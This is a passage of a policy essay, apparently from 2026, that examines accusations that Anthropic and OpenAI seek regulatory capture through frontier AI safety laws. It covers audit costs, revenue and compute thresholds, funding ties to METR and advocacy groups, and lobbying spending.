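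By August 2026, Sacks was attacking a different idea, a national body that would test and approve models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait in line for driver's licenses. The regulatory capture objection is stronger against this idea, because a small company with one product could run out of money while waiting for approval. None of the three state laws requires such approval.

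Sacks added the second accusation on September 13, the day after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. In a post that Townhall (2026) reproduced, he told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down by themselves, saying they had a duopoly on the most advanced models. He accused them of wanting an antitrust exemption so they could form a cartel. He also said METR was not independent because it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

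The labs would find it hard to slow down voluntarily. If Anthropic stopped training for three months and OpenAI didn't, Anthropic would lose customers and a dangerous model might still get built. The two could agree to stop together, but competitors who agree to limit what they produce risk breaking antitrust law. A legal duty on both would avoid both problems.

On October 17, Sacks wrote that some ideas in Anthropic's draft federal bill "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objected that the bill would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. On November 30, he estimated that today's leading models were trained with about 10^27 operations, 100 times the draft's threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks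 Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

Amodei wrote that burdening smaller companies "has never been our intent", as quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Soon afterward, Sacks asked whether Amodei knew what "his own lobbyists" were pushing for.

This is the best version of the first accusation because it concerns the wording of an actual bill. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 operations, and the price of that much computing is falling. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes a further argument from Sacks that big labs can spread fixed costs over a single family of models, while businesses that use many small custom models can't. If a hospital software company adapted a large open model, a badly drafted law might treat it as the developer of a frontier model.

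A low compute threshold does much less harm if a revenue or spending test also protects small companies. The state laws include such a test, so the objection applies much less to them than to a bill that relied on compute alone.

### Erickson's case, and the question of entry

Erick Erickson, a conservative commentator, made a fuller argument in a September Townhall column. He disclosed that Anthropic's model Claude had written nearly all of it, so its facts need checking.

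The column's historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new major airline. The board could keep new airlines out because an airline needed its permission to fly a route. California, New York and Illinois have no such power over AI companies. A federal agency that could block training or releases, as Amodei proposes, would be more like the airline board, and established companies would have more reason to try to influence it.

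Erickson's strongest evidence is that Amodei wanted the government to "mediate or at least enable" talks between labs about slowing down. A cartel would like that protection, but so would companies that honestly wanted to coordinate on safety without breaking the law. The terms they agreed on would make it easier to tell which they were. Newcomers could still compete under a published rule that lets any lab train a stronger model once it has secured its test environment, but not under a private schedule for who releases what and when.

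The column also contrasts audits, which cost large and small firms roughly the same, with liability, where damages grow with the harm a product does. Erickson noticed that Amodei's September essay did not mention product liability and inferred that Anthropic preferred audits because they were cheaper. Amodei has since responded in his November essay, quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that regulation should not weaken existing liability and that complying with regulation should not protect a company from lawsuits.

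Erickson names Meta as the competitor most exposed to the rules, because it releases open models. But he also writes that Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year, while Anthropic had lost at least $10 billion since 2021. Meta can afford an audit more easily than Anthropic can, so the cost of audits can't be the threat to Meta.

A rule that open models could not satisfy might threaten Meta. The newsletter amuse on X points out that nobody can recall a model's weights after publishing them. A law that allowed a release only if the developer could monitor or withdraw the model would therefore rule out open models, even if it never mentioned them. The state laws have no such condition, but some proposals for compulsory shutdown plans come close to imposing one. A legislature could limit a shutdown duty to copies that the developer controls, as SB 1047 did. That would leave the risk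 from other copies in place, so legislators would have to weigh safety against competition.

### What a $5 million audit would cost

Suppose an audit costs $5 million a year regardless of the company's size. Brundage and colleagues estimated costs that high only for the most demanding audits.

| Annual revenue | Audit as a share of revenue | Position under the Illinois law |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 5% | Exempt |
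| $600 million | 0.83% | Must have an audit if it has trained a frontier model |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | Must have an audit if it has trained a frontier model |

Sacks and Erickson are right that a fixed cost falls more heavily on smaller firms. The $600 million company pays about 83 times as large a share of its revenue as the $50 billion company, which is in the same range as Anthropic. (Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, cites a report that Anthropic's revenue had reached a pace of $65 billion a year.)

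The cost of an audit would hurt the company with $100 million in revenue most, but that company pays nothing. If the $600 million company spends $300 million training a frontier model, the audit adds less than 2% to that bill. Computing costs keep out far more competitors than audit costs do.

A frontier developer just below the revenue threshold might put off a sale until January to stay under it. If its revenue rose from $495 million to $505 million, it would earn an extra $10 million but owe $5 million for an audit, plus the cost of writing a framework and filing quarterly summaries. A company growing from $400 million to $600 million would be very unlikely to give up $200 million in sales to avoid a $5 million audit.

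A state could remove most of the disadvantage by paying the auditors itself and charging companies in proportion to their revenue. If the $600 million and $50 billion companies were the only two covered, the smaller would pay about $119,000 of the $10 million total audit cost and the larger about $9.9 million. If a lab supported compulsory audits but opposed this change, its critics would have a good argument that it was seeking regulatory capture.

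The exemption also depends on which law passes. The FRONTIER Act in Congress would cover some companies that have little revenue but spend heavily. Suppose a start-up has $100 million in revenue over three years and spends $1.5 billion on AI. Three yearly audits at $5 million each would cost it $15 million, or 15% of its revenue but only 1% of its AI spending. For a company that relies on investors' money, the share of spending is probably the better guide to whether it can afford the audits.

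### The companies' replies

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Such agreement doesn't answer the accusation, since a company can agree with the White House on energy policy and still want rules that hurt its rivals.

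Amodei gave a better answer a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He said that Anthropic had supported SB 53's $500 million exemption to protect start-ups and had proposed an early version of it. In an August 2026 post, he added that it had objected to a lower threshold in SB 1047, a bill it was "ambivalent" about. A company trying to keep small rivals out would not normally ask legislators to exempt them.

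He also argued, less persuasively, that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because tens of thousands of them were its customers. Anthropic makes money from a start-up that builds a legal research tool on Claude, but it could still want start-ups that train competing models to fail, because they take money away from it. Lawfare notes that start-ups contest Amodei's account of how well the laws shield them.

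Amodei also argues that Anthropic supports rules that bind Anthropic itself. It would face audits in Illinois, and the tests it favors would be stricter for the most advanced models than for less advanced ones. His proposed waiting period between models would also slow the leading companies first. If Anthropic finished a much stronger model in March, a competitor six months behind could keep working while Anthropic waited.

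Accepting a burden doesn't rule out capture, because a company can gain from a rule that burdens its rivals more. Anthropic had a safety policy years before California required a framework. A large competitor with weaker safety practices would have to hire staff and build procedures that Anthropic already has. The $500 million exemption doesn't remove this advantage, since it protects only small companies. But the advantage comes from making a rival do safety work, which also benefits the public if the work is useful.

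### The funding ties

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's $124 million first funding round in 2021, and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Erickson wrongly states in the column that Moskovitz led the round. Both men also fund AI safety causes, which critics say connects Anthropic to METR and to the groups that campaign for regulation.

#### METR

METR's list of funders confirms part of this account. It includes funding recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn directs much of his giving, and support from Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, whom Anthropic named as another investor in its first round. Other supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK government's AI Security Institute, have no such obvious connection.

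METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This rule used to be less strict, and METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to gifts from some lab employees and was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". The published rule doesn't cover investors, so a shareholder in Anthropic can still help fund METR.

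The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that METR receives money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Fortune (2025) confirmed the marriage and the job, and reported that Karnofsky was working on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

The funding claim is harder to confirm. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, does not appear under either name on METR's current list of funders, though the list is incomplete. In 2022, Open Philanthropy did recommend about $1.5 million for the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Although that grant is old and indirect, the connection is close. A former head of Open Philanthropy now works on a policy that METR has helped judge.

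Such ties are a good reason for METR to disclose its conflicts and for a state to want more than one auditor. They don't show that Anthropic controls METR's findings, and METR's critical reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in May and November 2026 are some evidence that it doesn't.

The American Conservative also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If accurate, this would be a more direct conflict of interest than any donation to METR, because the money comes from Anthropic itself. But $200 million a year is many times what even the most demanding audit should cost, so the contract may well include other work.

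#### Advocacy groups

The advocacy groups' ties to Tallinn became an issue after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned on September 8, 2026, and wrote a post accusing the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Nathan Calvin of Encode, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project were among the first to share it.

According to amuse on X, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grant recommendations include $516,000 for Encode, more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project, and $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute. The last grant is weaker evidence about Wildeford, whose organization has a different name. The newsletter concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone to post.

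These groups share a funder with a stake in Anthropic, and readers should know that when the groups call for regulation. The claim that this funding amounts to control is much weaker. A month after Coxon resigned, Calvin publicly attacked Anthropic's draft bill, which someone working on Anthropic's behalf would be unlikely to do. Sacks could reply that the groups still push for more regulation, even when they criticize Anthropic. But then the evidence shows only that Tallinn, like donors to any cause, funds people who share his concerns, in this case a fear of AI.

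Anthropic's proposals also don't guarantee METR a role. Under its October draft, each company would choose its own evaluator, so Meta could refuse to hire METR. Amodei's November essay suggests using government evaluators or government-licensed private groups. Either plan could go wrong, but neither would let Anthropic choose who inspects its competitors.

### Weak rules to prevent strong ones

Safety advocates see the freedom to choose an evaluator as a sign of the third kind of capture. They object that the October draft would replace state laws with federal rules that require too little of Anthropic. thezvi reports that law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan called the bill "astonishingly bad" and that Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, said it would make it harder for a court to restrict an AI that threatened everyone.

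thezvi found the timing especially suspicious. Anthropic was circulating the draft when only a few weeks remained in which a Republican Congress could pass a law overriding the states. The FRONTIER Act, a stronger bill in several respects, had been available since July. He concluded that the company's policy team had put business interests and political risk ahead of safety.

The journalist Kelsey Piper offered a different explanation, that Anthropic was terrified of giving the executive branch a flexible power to stop its work. The company had some reason for this fear, because the federal government had forced it to suspend its best models in June. Fear of political abuse could lead even a sincere company to insist on a judge and a high standard of proof, but it explains the draft's limits on the federal government much better than its restrictions on the states.

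Mother Jones (2026) reported that Anthropic told Politico the draft contained "sensible policies" it had been advocating since June. Anthropic then promised to revise the wording on state law. By November 30, Amodei was saying that a federal bill should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. That position is hard to reconcile with the October text. The company may have listened to its critics, or the essay and the lobbying may never have been closely coordinated.

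Some lawmakers think even the November plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," Casar wrote, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

Sacks says the October draft reaches too far and safety advocates say it does too little, and both could be right. A bill could cover many small developers while requiring almost nothing difficult of the largest labs. Each small firm would then have to pay for lawyers and auditors, and the public would gain little safety. That design would fit Stigler's theory better than any other.

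### Lobbying and political money

Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones. It has also spent at least $90,000 in California over the past year to support policies that favor building data centers. These figures show that the company wants influence, but some of its lobbying has nothing to do with safety rules.

Opponents of state AI laws have had more money for elections than supporters have. Leading the Future, a political group that favors light national rules, announced in August 2025 that it had more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave in a personal capacity. The group chose Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, as its first target. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would give $20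 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Both figures are early commitments, not totals for the 2026 elections.

If Anthropic's donation is evidence of capture, the larger sum on the other side needs the same scrutiny. Investors in AI start-ups gain from fewer rules, and Sacks is a venture capitalist. Neither his interests nor Anthropic's show that the arguments he and Amodei make are wrong.

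OpenAI's record is harder to interpret because its position has changed so much. It lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, testified for the Illinois law in May 2026, and asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August. (Engadget dates its earlier opposition to 2024, which fits SB 1047, since SB 53 did not exist until 2025.) On September 9, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four California bills. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* quotes Lehane as writing that the "policy window is open, for now".

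The Hugging Face attack may have changed minds at OpenAI. It also made new laws more likely, which gave the company a reason to help write them. The timing of OpenAI's August request fits both explanations, but its content is slight evidence for the second. OpenAI asked for a duty to monitor for serious incidents but not explicitly for a duty to report them, and a company that mainly wanted outside scrutiny would probably have asked for both.

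Brockman's position is also difficult to interpret. He and Sam Altman called for limits on superintelligence in their November memo, but his political donations had gone to a group that campaigned against a sponsor of one of the strictest state bills. A person can want national limits and oppose state ones, though the donations are better evidence than the memo of which laws he was willing to fight.

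### Telling capture from sincere support

A company's interest in a rule is a reason to read the rule carefully, but it does not make the rule bad. A trucking company that already replaces its brakes on time and supports compulsory brake inspections would gain from them because careless rivals would have to spend more, but other drivers would gain too. Kahn makes a similar point about restaurants. Big chains can follow food safety rules more cheaply than a family business can, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, and few people would rather have no rules.

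American meat inspection shows that the details of a law can matter more than whether a company supports it. Chicago's largest meatpackers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it helped them sell to Europe. When Congress strengthened the rules in 1906, the dispute was largely over who would pay. The packers won, so taxpayers kept paying the inspectors while smaller competitors had to meet the new standards. Malone News tells this story as a warning about AI. But people still needed safe meat, and Congress could have kept the inspections and charged the large packers for them.

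The state AI laws differ from the meat law on both points. They exempt small companies from the heaviest duties, and New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of running the system. These differences are fairly strong evidence against the first accusation as it applies to the state laws, but they would not defend a future federal law that dropped the exemptions.

Sincerity is harder to judge. Albergotti (2025), who had covered companies for years, concluded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". The article also quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who agrees that Anthropic's staff are worried but thinks the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can solve. People can believe in a cause that also suits them, whether or not they notice that it does. Legislators don't have to settle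 the question, because a company's sincerity doesn't determine whether the rule it proposes is good.

The companies' behavior when safety and profit conflict would be more useful evidence. Anthropic says it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Critics on X suggested that it had simply fallen behind schedule. An outside evaluator with access to its plans could determine which is true.

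Private bill drafts are also better evidence than public essays. If Anthropic's revised bill keeps the low compute threshold without exempting small firms, Sacks's accusation will be much stronger. If it still stops states from going further, the safety advocates will have the better case. It would be hard to explain the bill as any of the three kinds of capture if it exempted small developers, let states add their own requirements and gave the government a workable way to halt a dangerous model.

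The laws' effects will also provide evidence. California and New York could count how many new companies start training frontier models each year, and how many report revenue just under $500 million. A cluster below the threshold would suggest that companies were avoiding the rules. The second accusation now lacks support, but it would gain some if auditors repeatedly found more faults at labs with no ties to the auditors' funders than at similar labs with such ties.
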